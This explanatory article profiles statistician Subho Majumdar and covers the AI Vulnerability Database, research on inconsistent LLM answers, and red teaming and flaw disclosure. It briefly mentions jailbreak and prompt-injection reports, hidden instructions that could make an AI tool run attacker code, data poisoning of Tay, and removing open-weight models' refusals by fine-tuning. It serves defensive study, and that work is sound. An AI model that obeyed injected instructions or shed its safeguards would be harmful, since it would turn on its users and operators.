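# Subho Majumdar on the AI Vulnerability Database and defences against harmful fine-tuning

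## Who is Subho Majumdar, and what have they worked on?

Subhabrata (Subho) Majumdar is a statistician who works on the reliability and security of artificial intelligence. Majumdar co-founded the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public record of the ways AI systems fail, and has co-written papers on whether developers can protect an AI model from misuse once they have released it. Majumdar joined the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore as an assistant professor of decision sciences on 19 January 2026, according to the institute's staff notice, *Dr. Subhabrata Majumdar*.

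Majumdar studied at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata (bachelor's degree 2010, master's 2012) and received a PhD in statistics from the University of Minnesota in 2017. The early publications listed in Majumdar's *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2026 are about predicting whether a chemical causes mutations, the Zika virus, and preventing lead poisoning in children. After a postdoctoral year at the University of Florida, Majumdar moved to industry, working at AT&T Labs from 2018, on the security research team of the software company Splunk from 2021, at the video-streaming service Twitch from 2022, and at the insurer GEICO in 2023. Majumdar wrote papers with AT&T colleagues on differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member.

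In 2023 Majumdar co-founded Vijil, a start-up that helps companies build and run AI agents, and led its AI work until 2025. Some older profiles, including Majumdar's own page from 2025, still list Vijil as Majumdar's current job.

Much of the later work borrows from computer security, including its terms. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. AVID uses "vulnerability" to mean a recurring failure, supported by reports of concrete cases. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a plan or system could fail, often by acting as an adversary. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta object that AI developers have narrowed it to searching for flaws in individual models.

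Majumdar also works on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. Someone with a copy can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Representation Noising, a 2024 method that Majumdar co-authored, is meant to make that harder. Majumdar now focuses on the theory behind such defences. IIM Bangalore's faculty profile, *Subhabrata Majumdar*, lists the foundations of AI security and alignment as a particular interest and includes *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) among the working papers.

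### The Trustworthy ML Initiative

The Trustworthy ML Initiative, a volunteer network for machine learning (ML) researchers, preceded AVID. Lakkaraju, Hooker and colleagues announced it on a research mailing list in October 2020. They used "trustworthy ML" to mean models that are accurate, explainable, fair, robust and protective of privacy, and that account for the difference between cause and correlation. They said that newcomers faced too many papers with no clear place to start, and that good work by junior researchers went unseen. The Initiative would collect teaching material, give those researchers a platform and build a community.

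The Initiative had more than one founder. Nine people signed its announcement as organisers and advisers, including Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard, Sara Hooker (then at Google Brain) and Majumdar (then at AT&T Labs). Stanford HAI's *Himabindu Lakkaraju* lists Lakkaraju as a co-founder, while RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Dr. Subho Majumdar*, credits Majumdar with founding the Initiative.

In the first year, the organisers ran an online seminar every two weeks, with short slots for students. On 28 October 2021 they marked the anniversary with a half-day "un-symposium", held jointly with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its theme was the gap between research on trustworthy models and what companies deploy in high-stakes settings, according to the programme on the Trustworthy ML Initiative's *previous Symposiums* page. Majumdar moderated the panel on interdisciplinary research. In one of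 the afternoon's discussion rooms, participants discussed whether unfairness is a security risk, a question close to the premise of Majumdar's later projects.

The Trustworthy ML Initiative then held mentorship events and reading groups in 2022, according to its *thursday series* page. At its next symposium, on 27 October 2022, Majumdar led a discussion on whether bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, were the future of the field. Two months later Bias Buccaneers, another group that Majumdar co-founded, held its first bug bounty contest. The Initiative's website shows no events after that October and no notice of closure, so the Initiative is probably dormant.

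### A book for people who build models

*Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Pruksachatkun, McAteer and Majumdar, 2023) is a book for engineers and data scientists who already know how to train a model. It teaches them how to explain a model's outputs to the people who depend on them, find and fix unfairness and privacy leaks, and defend a system against attack. It also covers problems that need human intervention. The first chapter, on privacy, begins with the ways someone could attack a machine-learning system. The book came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, so it predates most of the chatbots and agents that companies now use.

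The choice of audience fits a view Majumdar gave in a Hello Future interview, *the bounty hunters gunning for algorithmic bias*. Majumdar said businesses have extensive guidelines on AI, "but no one knows how to apply them", and attributed this to engineers being unaware of the ethical issues and talking too little with management.

### When a new wording changes the answer

Unlike most security work, one line of Majumdar's research concerns a failure that needs no attacker, in which a language model gives contradictory answers to the same question when it is worded differently. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the model correctly answered early January. Asked "At what point is the Earth nearest to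 the Sun?", it named aphelion, around 4 July, which is when the Earth is farthest away. In the second, more worrying example, the model said that a victim of domestic violence in the United States cannot drop the charges, but said that the victim can when the question was phrased differently.

To study the problem one first has to measure it. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, started from an older measure that counts how often a model gives identical answers to different wordings of a question. That works for one-word answers. It fails for sentences, because "early January" and "around January 3" would count as a disagreement. Their change was to ask whether two answers mean the same. For answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to $n$ wordings of a question, the score is

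$$\text{Cons}_{\text{sem}}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

where $f$ is a function, in practice usually another language model, that rates how well two answers agree. If $f$ gives 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, the score is simply the share of pairs that agree. Suppose a model answers five wordings, and four answers match while the fifth does not. Of the 20 ordered pairs 12 agree, so the score is 0.6. One stray answer in five thus costs 40% of the score.

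The choice of $f$ matters, and the researchers compared several candidates with human judgement. Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or not. Entailment, which tests whether one answer follows from the other, matched their labels best, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.32 for counting shared words.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which can lead a model to repeat a popular misconception. The researchers generated 8,956 rewordings by machine, filtered them with a classifier and then by hand, and kept 3,962. They tested four of Meta's OPT models on these, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, and tested the much bigger GPT-3 on a random sample of 100 questions. The way a model picked its words had the largest effect. The largest OPT model scored 37.6 out of 100 on a paraphrase-based version of the measure when it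 always took the most likely next word, but only 14.2 when it picked words partly at random. The researchers also found that consistency rose with model size. The GPT-3 results support this, but the OPT results do so only weakly, since the smallest OPT model scored 26.1 on entailment and the largest 27.4.

Their most useful finding is that consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10 between human consistency labels and either measure of accuracy). A developer who tests only for accuracy can therefore miss inconsistent answers. The figure comes from a single small model, though, and from questions on which a model can give the same false answer to every rewording, so it may not hold elsewhere. The paper won the best paper award at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference.

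#### Chain of Guidance

The 2025 paper is an attempt at a remedy. Its method, Chain of Guidance, begins with a language model that rewrites a question in set ways, for instance by swapping in synonyms or changing the sentence structure. Three steps follow:

1. The model answers each rewording separately.
2. It cuts each answer down to a word or two.
3. It sees the short answers as a multiple-choice list, together with the original correct answer and a "don't know" option, and picks one for each rewording.

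Raj and colleagues tried this on nine models. They had GPT-4 write four rewordings of every TruthfulQA question, which made 4,085 questions in all. Entailment scores rose for every model:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 27.5 | 57.9 |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3 family) | 35.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.2 | 90.0 |

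These gains are less impressive than they look, because a model that chooses from a short list gives consistent answers more often than one that writes freely, and here the list includes the right answer. A chatbot in use has no such list. The method makes more sense as a way to produce training data, and the researchers later used it for this. They had GPT-4 generate consistent sets of questions and answers, then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on them.

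They report that the fine-tuned models became more than twice as consistent. For Llama 3 8B, trained on TruthfulQA material and tested on the tenth of the questions held back, most of the gain came from full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, rather than from the Chain of Guidance data. The entailment score rose from 21.6 to 50.1 with full fine-tuning without that data, and to 53.1 with it. With LoRA, a technique that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the weights, the score was 23.6 without the data and 27.0 with it, again a difference of about three points.

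Full fine-tuning also did more damage. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell significantly. A larger training set made the side effects worse, and the researchers write that full fine-tuning on the larger set of Chain of Guidance data left models "unusable in a number of other tasks". They recommend LoRA for practical use, although its gain in consistency was modest. LoRA is also cheap, and it cost about $7.50 to generate the smaller data set and train Llama 2 7B on it with this method. But the LoRA models carried little of their new consistency over to other sets of questions, whereas the fully fine-tuned models carried over a good deal.

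A model could also score well by being wrong in the same way every time, so the researchers had people check whether Llama 2 7B's answers were correct. With LoRA and the new data, the share of answer pairs in which both were correct rose from 32.6% to 34.7%, and accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.1%. Results remained weak for long answers, partly because the metric fails on them. One long reply scored low even though it meant the same as the reference answer.

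#### Does the problem persist?

The models in both papers are now old. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions, and removed randomness from the models' choice of words. The 2022 paper had found randomness to be the largest source of inconsistency, but even without it, answers varied with the wording of the question. For some models, up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong when reworded, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting answers. Average accuracy still typically changed by no more than five percentage points, because many of the switches cancelled out. Some rewordings may have changed a question's meaning, but human checkers accepted 92–98% of those they examined, so this can explain only a small part of the effect.

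The evidence for newer systems is more indirect. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes a small test with 30 everyday queries, in which rewording a query changed the set of websites cited 83% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 13% of the time for the older GPT-4o. However, a model can cite different sources and still give the same answer. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

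Users also do not always want a model to give the same answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts an agent that writes code in an automated pipeline, where the same input should give the same output, with a brainstorming tool that would be useless if it offered the same ideas every time. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, a review that Majumdar co-wrote, also accept that some inconsistency can be desirable, and add that visible inconsistency may prompt people to check what a model tells them. They write that fine-tuning methods, including their own, "primarily address symptoms rather than the fundamental causes". They instead want research into how models represent meaning internally, and models that developers train for consistency from the start.

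## How does the AI Vulnerability Database record failures?

AVID began in 2022 as a community project to sort AI failures under a single scheme. In the project's first blog post, *Hello World!*, Sasikanth wrote that companies were using AI in many critical applications, although models can be unfair or unreliable, or can leak private data. Majumdar announced the first release in *Introducing AVID v0.1*. It had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, and he invited the public to send in more.

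*AI vulnerability Database (AVID)*, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists Majumdar and a dozen other members. The others include Jekaterina Novikova, Carol Anderson and Harsh Raj, who also worked with Majumdar on the consistency research, and Leon Derczynski, who created the testing tool garak. AVID's parent organisation is now the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)* (2025).

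In a 2023–2024 project at Columbia University, another member, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, took up the question of who decides what goes into the shared database. Brown Institute's *AVID* describes the project's plans for a community-led editorial process and taxonomy, a governance structure that lets outsiders take part, and workshops and user studies.

### Reports and vulnerabilities

AVID keeps vulnerabilities, the recurring failures, separate from reports of single cases. AVID illustrates this in its documentation with gender bias in BERT, an older language model from Google. The bias is the vulnerability, and two reports support it. One measures bias in how the model completes sentences, and the other measures whether it reinforces gender stereotypes about professions. (The documentation gives the wrong number for the second report. The record with that number is about a different model.)

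AVID's *Database*, the page that lists every record, sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- **Issue:** a qualitative finding from one sample or a handful.
- **Advisory:** a qualitative finding from several incidents.
- **Measurement:** a numerical result, with the data and the metric behind it.
- **Detection:** a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

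Only the five reports from 2022 are detections. AVID published a measurement for every later test, so developers must judge for themselves whether the result is bad enough to matter.

### The original taxonomy

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two views of the database's own taxonomy. The effect view, for auditors, classifies problems by what went wrong, and the lifecycle view, for developers, classifies them by the stage of development they belong to.

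The effect view has three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance. Security includes ordinary software vulnerabilities and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Ethics includes unfair treatment of groups and toxic output. Performance is broader than its name suggests. AVID's *Performance* divides it into four categories:

- **Data issues:** changes over time in the model's inputs or in the correct outputs, misleading correlations, missing or poor data, and feedback loops in which an AI system affects the data that people later collect.
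- **Model issues:** outputs that change when the input changes slightly, poor results on unfamiliar data, trouble with large volumes of data, and inaccuracy.
- **Privacy:** anonymisation, randomisation (adding noise to data, as in differential privacy) and encryption.
- **Safety:** psychological, physical, socioeconomic and environmental harm.

The contradictory answers that Majumdar and colleagues studied would fit under model issues. The three entries under privacy are less clear because they name protections, so a developer has to read each one as a failure to provide that protection. "Environmental safety" is so broad that it could cover almost any environmental damage involving AI.

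The lifecycle view has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. AVID took these stages from CRISP-DM, a widely used process for data-mining projects. The stages suit a team that collects data and trains its own model. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model does little of the early work, so most of its failures would probably fall under deployment.

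One failure can have several codes. AVID's *Schema* gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. AVID filed the failure under data poisoning, because users had corrupted the data Tay learned from, and under group fairness and toxicity. It listed the lifecycle stage as deployment. AVID writes these codes in a format from MISP, a system that security teams use to share information about threats, so other tools can read them.

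### One record, field by field

AVID-2026-R0010 is a report on a flaw in DB-GPT, an open-source framework for building applications that combine language models with databases. AVID classes the flaw as path traversal, meaning the software does not properly check which file a request refers to. This lets an attacker reach files that should be off limits and, in this case, delete any file on the server.

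After the description, the record lists the developer and the deployer, which are the same group here. It then lists the affected "artifact", which can be a dataset, a model or, like DB-GPT, a system. AVID's own codes come next, with Security as the domain, software vulnerability as the subcategory and deployment as the lifecycle stage.

The severity score comes from CVSS, a standard scale that runs from 0 to 10. The DB-GPT flaw scores 8.2, which counts as high. An attacker can exploit it over a network without having an account or tricking anyone into helping. The flaw exposes no confidential data, but it can take the service down. The record also includes a code from CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

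The last fields are less helpful. AVID labels the report an advisory, a type meant for findings from several incidents, but the record mentions no incident. The credits field is empty, so a reader cannot tell who found the flaw. The report is dated 20 March 2025, the day the flaw's entry appeared in CVE, the system that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. AVID added the record about a year later.

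That entry already contained most of this information. OSV's *CVE-2024-10830* (2025), a copy of it in a database of open-source flaws, has the same description and score. AVID mainly adds its taxonomy codes and the report type, so a developer who already tracks CVEs would learn almost nothing new. The record also does not name a version of DB-GPT that fixes the problem. The flaw is not specific to AI, since path traversal occurs in all kinds of web software. The AI matters more in other AVID records, such as one about GPT Academic, a tool for researchers, where instructions hidden in a model's input could let an attacker run code.

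### Why not use an existing database?

AVID overlaps with three older efforts. CVE covers software flaws. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues ways people can deliberately attack AI systems, with case studies. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems in use. The project behind modsys, a tool that can write AVID reports, describes AVID as a bridge between ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE.

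AVID keeps a separate database mainly because many failures need no attacker. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines vulnerabilities to include both flaws that malicious people can exploit and unintended problems such as demographic bias, poor-quality datasets and high sensitivity to small changes in the input. The reasons it gives are that such failures can have a lasting effect on the world and that developers release models with "very little structured, reproducible information on their downstream risks".

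The model that contradicted itself about domestic violence charges supports this argument. It has no software bug that would qualify for a CVE number. No attacker was involved, so the failure does not belong in ATLAS. The AI Incident Database would include the failure only after it had harmed someone, or nearly had, but a tester could file an AVID report as soon as they noticed the problem.

Each kind of record answers a different question for a developer:

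| Record | What it can tell a developer | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | Whether software they use has a known flaw, and often how severe it is | Whether a model is biased or unreliable |
| ATLAS case study | How someone attacked an AI system | How a system fails when nobody attacks it |
| AI Incident Database entry | What has gone wrong in real use | How to reproduce the failure in a particular model |
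| AVID report | How a named model or product failed, and on what evidence | Whether the failure recurs, or how often users meet it |
| AVID vulnerability | That a failure is more than a one-off | The exact test and result, for which they need the reports |

An AVID report is only as reproducible as the evidence its contributor supplies. Another developer can check a benchmark result if the report includes the data and metric, but a failure seen in one conversation with a chatbot may be impossible to reproduce, especially after the company has updated the model.

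### The 2026 rebuild

AVID grew slowly after its launch. It had planned a full version 1 for the end of summer 2023, but it numbered only three reports for that year and none for 2024. It relaunched in March 2026. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar explained that the original database dated from when most AI systems made narrow decisions, whereas millions of people now use chatbots and agents every day.

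AVID therefore narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI. This covers open-weight generative models, models that companies offer only through their own services, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. Older records stay in the database as "legacy" entries, but many of the systems in them fall outside the new scope, such as predictive policing software, self-driving cars and a scoring system for teachers. These systems can still do serious harm, but anyone who wants to follow their failures now has to look elsewhere.

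The relaunch added 277 reports from four groups of sources:

- CVE entries for flaws in AI software, which AVID took from digests by the security company Mileva.
- Results from garak, from the testing framework Inspect AI, and from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that collects ways to get around a model's safeguards.
- CVE entries for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.
- Failures that Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard had reported.

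AVID also released software that automates much of the recording. It can import ATLAS case studies, entries from the National Vulnerability Database and results from garak and Inspect AI. Another tool uses an AI agent to read a web page and draft a report from it. Majumdar wrote that almost all early contributors had struggled with AVID's long submission form, and this tool should spare them from filling it in. Someone still has to check the drafts, because an agent can misread a page.

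Finally, AVID's taxonomy became one of several ways to sort the same records. Users can also sort them by CVSS scores, ATLAS techniques or a scheme of their own. Majumdar reasons that a security team, a policy team and an engineer each think about risk differently, and that no single taxonomy covers everything that can go wrong with AI. The AI Incident Database takes a similar approach, and its *List of taxonomies* includes one scheme for types of harm and another for technical causes.

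#### What the database contains

On 23 March 2026 AVID listed 740 reports and 40 vulnerabilities. It had numbered 707 of the reports for 2026:

| Reports numbered 2026 | Count |
|---|---|
| Single garak test results | 511 |
| Software flaws with a CVE number | 93 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections (ways to get around a model's safeguards or hijack its instructions) | 66 |
| Other flaws in AI products, such as coding assistants | 30 |
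| Inspect AI benchmark results | 7 |

The total of 740 makes the database look broader than it is. The 511 garak results come from six models, because AVID files each of garak's tests as a separate report. Five of the models have 88 reports each. The number of reports depends on which models AVID chose to test, so a model with 88 is not necessarily worse than a model with none. A report can also be a measurement that records a good score.

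Most of the new reports are about attacks, although AVID was created mainly because of unintended failures. The seven Inspect AI results all concern social bias, however, and some garak tests look for mistakes that need no attacker, such as recommending software packages that do not exist. The focus on attacks may reflect the supply of reports more than AVID's policy, since security researchers already publish their findings in standard formats that are easy to import.

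One entry reports a way around a filter made by Vijil, the company Majumdar co-founded. The database has similar entries for Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Majumdar promised a new release every one to two weeks, and AVID kept to this at first. Its list of 23 March has 430 more reports for 2026 than the number given in the relaunch announcement, including batches dated 16 and 17 March. It is unclear whether AVID kept up the pace after that.

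### What counts as an AI vulnerability?

AVID added no vulnerabilities in the relaunch and will add none for now. All 40 vulnerabilities in the database date from 2022 and 2023. Majumdar says this is because the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID wants to work with practitioners and research organisations on a standard definition.

The disagreement is partly about whether a vulnerability requires an attacker. In computer security, a vulnerability is normally a weakness that someone can exploit. Gender bias in BERT does not fit that definition, yet AVID uses it as the standard example of a vulnerability. The narrower definition has practical advantages. If an attacker can delete files on a server, everyone agrees that this is a flaw, and a developer can usually fix it and show that the fix works. With bias, someone has to decide how much is too much, and it may never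 be clear when the problem is solved. But the broader definition also covers failures that hurt people without anyone intending it.

AVID's own records show that the term "vulnerability" is hard to apply. Its 2022 vulnerabilities include a security robot that fell into a fountain, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car, and a Facebook mistranslation that led to an arrest. Each of these is a single incident rather than a recurring failure. AVID also had only eight reports from 2022 and 2023, so most of its 40 vulnerabilities had no report of their own. In a few cases the two kinds of record barely differ. For example, a report and a vulnerability are both titled "ChatGPT fails to follow lexical constraints".

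The pause is a significant concession, because AVID had modelled its vulnerabilities on CVE entries and has the word "vulnerability" in its name. The project now collects evidence of failures without deciding which of them amount to a vulnerability. AVID's *Base Classes*, part of the earlier documentation, defined reports as occurrences of a vulnerability. AVID now defines them as occurrences of a failure in general-purpose AI, so a report no longer has to be tied to a vulnerability.

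Even so, the decision seems sensible. Well-documented evidence will stay useful whichever definition the field adopts, and AVID can group the reports later. A premature definition could force it to reclassify hundreds of records. Until then, developers have to group the reports themselves. A developer who wants to know whether a model is generally easy to hijack must find the relevant results among its 88 garak reports and draw an overall conclusion from them.

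AVID has not updated all of its pages to match. The FAQ still gives the broad definition, while the database page describes AVID's definition as a working one. In April 2026 the home page still gave AVID's old mission of covering AI models, datasets and systems of every kind.

### Who uses it?

Several other projects have connected their tools to AVID. Dora and Majumdar, in *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan*, describe how users of Giskard, an open-source testing tool, can export their results as AVID reports. According to Giskard's *AVID*, the integration is meant to make reporting more standard and findings easy to share. 0DIN labels its attack categories with AVID's codes, among others. VulnCheck's *AI Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that the security-data company added AVID to its service in December 2025.

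These links show that other organisations find AVID's format and records worth supporting. They are weaker evidence that developers consult the database before choosing a model or releasing a product, which was its original purpose. OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases, but this is weak evidence that developers don't use the database, because the entry relies on users to submit examples and still describes AVID's plans for 2023.

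## How does Majumdar think AI systems should be tested and their flaws disclosed?

A database such as AVID can only record failures that someone has already found. Majumdar's fullest account of how to look for them is *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, his 2025 paper with Brian Pendleton, founding director of AVID's parent organisation, and Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In a note that opens their blog version, *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, Pendleton explains that Gupta suggested the paper but died before they could finish it. Pendleton then asked Majumdar to help complete it, so the argument is the work of all three.

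### What red teaming used to mean

The term comes from war games. In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers played out battles on a table, with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Defense Department set up permanent red teams to question accepted views, and the army taught officers how to challenge assumptions. In computer security, the National Security Agency began asking independent evaluators in the 1980s to act as attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems.

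Majumdar and colleagues conclude from this history that red teaming is a way of thinking critically about a whole plan, ideally before anyone carries it out. A team should ask what it has done, or left undone, that could make the system fail in real use. Lawyers, managers and experts on the setting where people will use the system should take part alongside engineers.

The three argue that AI companies have reduced this to trying to get bad outputs from a finished model. They accept that such tests find real problems, but the tests come after the company has decided what to build, for whom and with what data. They also dislike testers competing to collect clever "gotcha" flags, and would prefer a discussion in which people can admit to blind spots without being blamed.

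### The model and the system around it

The paper divides red teaming into two levels. At the model level, testers look for the limits of what a model can do, unusual cases that reveal unexpected behaviour, and risks that come from the model itself. At the system level, a team questions the whole project through seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement.

To take an invented example, suppose an online shop wants an AI agent that answers customers and issues refunds. A model-level team would check whether the agent insults people, invents a returns policy or reveals private information. Suppose it passes. A system-level team could still find all of these problems:

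| Stage | What the team examines | What it might find at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, and what the system must never do | A web form could handle most refunds, and nobody has decided which requests need a human |
| Design | How the parts interact, and how people might misuse them | The agent refunds any order number it receives without checking who is asking |
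| Data | Whose cases are missing, and what private information is included | The past chats used for training include few customers writing in a second language |
| Development | Outside code, and connections to existing systems | A compromised software library exposes the payment system |
| Deployment | Heavy use, and failures in other services | The payment service fails during the holidays, but the agent keeps confirming refunds |
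| Maintenance | Slow decline that the usual metrics miss | The returns policy has changed, but the agent still quotes the old one |
| Retirement | Leftover data, and anything that still depends on the system | Customers' addresses remain in a forgotten backup |

The missing identity check is the clearest example of a flaw that model testing can miss. The agent's replies could all be polite and accurate while the shop sends money to strangers. Someone who reads only those replies would not see the flaw, because it is in what the surrounding software allows the agent to do.

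Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to consider slower effects on people. For instance, if the agent wrongly refuses refunds, some customers may stop complaining, and the shop could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

Majumdar made a similar point on his own when AVID relaunched in 2026, writing that many of the most important AI failures now happen at the system level. One example was a flaw in the AI software Lunary that let people bypass its permission checks, much like the flaw in the invented shop.

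### Who should hear about a flaw?

A flaw in one company's model often exists in another's. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports a flaw to those who can fix it, under agreed rules, before anyone makes it public. They want three things in place:

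- a standard form for reporting flaws;
- a centre that sends each report to everyone it affects;
- legal protection, or "safe harbour", for people who test systems in good faith.

Organisations could use tags to choose which of the centre's reports they receive. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The three credit this scheme to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They mainly add a connection between disclosure and the rest of a company's testing, so that each finding leads to further checks.

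#### What exists in 2026

The first two parts now exist in an early form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. AVID, Majumdar's own database, did neither, so it lacked some of what the 2025 paper recommends.

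The researchers then consulted 49 experts, three of them from AVID and its parent organisation, and built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. Someone who finds a flaw can fill it in once and send the report to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases. The researchers developed the form with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and say that the recipients listed on it have committed to taking part. The version they presented was an early demo, and a developer can still ignore a report it receives.

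Legal protection is further behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still treats a legal safe harbour as a proposal, and recommends protecting only testers who meet certain conditions. Until such a law exists, developers could promise in their own terms not to retaliate against testers. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard framework for such promises in January, and claims it will make research faster and safer. According to CyberScoop, the framework builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the framework is voluntary, so it does little for people testing the products of companies that have not adopted it.

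#### When nobody can fix the flaw

Coordinated disclosure works best when the developer can use the period of secrecy to prepare a fix, but many AI flaws have no known fix. As Sinha and colleagues point out, researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and have made little progress on preventing it. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

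Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure periods and coordination among more organisations. But a longer period delays warning users about the risk, and it is hard to say when it should end if no fix is coming. Majumdar and colleagues do not discuss this problem, although they say that several organisations may need to act on the same flaw.

### How strong is the argument?

Majumdar and colleagues report no experiment, and do not show that a team following their seven stages finds more problems than one that only tests the model, or that the extra work is worthwhile. They also acknowledge that security practice may not transfer to AI, because AI systems behave less predictably and depend more on their social setting. To follow the advice, companies would need to reorganise and would need tools that do not exist yet.

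Their complaint that AI red teaming is too narrow has better evidence behind it. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. Published research may differ from what companies do in private.

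The two papers disagree more about what should happen next. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, and they see imitating a realistic attacker as its defining feature. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating red teaming as purely adversarial. At the invented shop, a team thinking like a thief would probably find the missing identity check, but it would be less likely to notice the outdated returns policy, which hurts customers even when nobody is attacking.

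On the other hand, thinking about attackers helps a team decide where to start. The team can rank threats by likelihood and potential damage, then test the worst first. Majumdar and colleagues also tell companies to prioritise by risk, but mainly after the team has found the problems. Their seven stages raise dozens of questions, which could take a small team months. Any careful manager should ask some of these questions anyway, such as whether the project needs AI at all. Calling the process red teaming may add little unless doing so gives someone the authority to stop the project.

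Sinha and colleagues also oppose new disclosure centres just for AI, since computer security already has institutions for this. A compromise seems possible, because FLARE-AI's designers want to connect existing reporting systems rather than replace them. Two of the designers work at CERT, a security coordination body in the same Carnegie Mellon institute as Sinha and Grimes.

#### What red teams say about their work

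For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming generative AI in China. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. One tester worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and checked whether the system would reproduce them. Few interviewees used research on users to decide which harms to look for. These findings fit the complaint that red teaming comes too late and covers too little.

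But the interviews suggest that a broader idea of red teaming would not be enough. One team testing a weather prediction system reached its backend and paused the sensors that fed it. This was the kind of system-level flaw that Majumdar and colleagues want people to find. The team's leaders were furious and ordered it to stop attacking, because they wanted the defending team to win. Another tester's boss hinted at the same thing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

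These testers already knew how to look beyond the model, but they lacked the power to make anyone act on what they found. Majumdar and colleagues say that companies must follow up on findings, or red teaming is just a performance, but they say little about how a junior tester could overrule a manager who has a launch date to meet. Seventeen interviews in one country cannot show how common this problem is elsewhere.

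### Opening the search to outsiders

When a manager is reluctant, people outside the company can look for flaws. Bias Buccaneers, the group Majumdar co-founded, tried this with contests about bias. Majumdar told Hello Future that the wider public, "and not only developers", should confront the problem.

The first contest opened on 20 October 2022 at a conference on AI security, according to the group's own account in OECD's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*. (Hello Future gives December, which may be when it ended.) Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) report in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* that participants received 15,000 computer-generated images of faces and had to build a model that labelled each one by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. The scoring covered overall accuracy and how much accuracy differed between groups. The prizes totalled $16,000.

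This differed from a normal bug bounty because participants built a new model instead of looking for flaws in one already in use. It also required programming skills, which excluded much of the public that Majumdar hoped to involve. The group had expected to hold at least two more contests in 2023, but Kucenko and colleagues found no other contests and no published results from the first. They also found that the website no longer worked. Other organisers had trouble reaching a wider public too. Most bias bounties that Kucenko and colleagues studied were open to everyone, but the winners mainly had technical backgrounds.

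#### DEF CON

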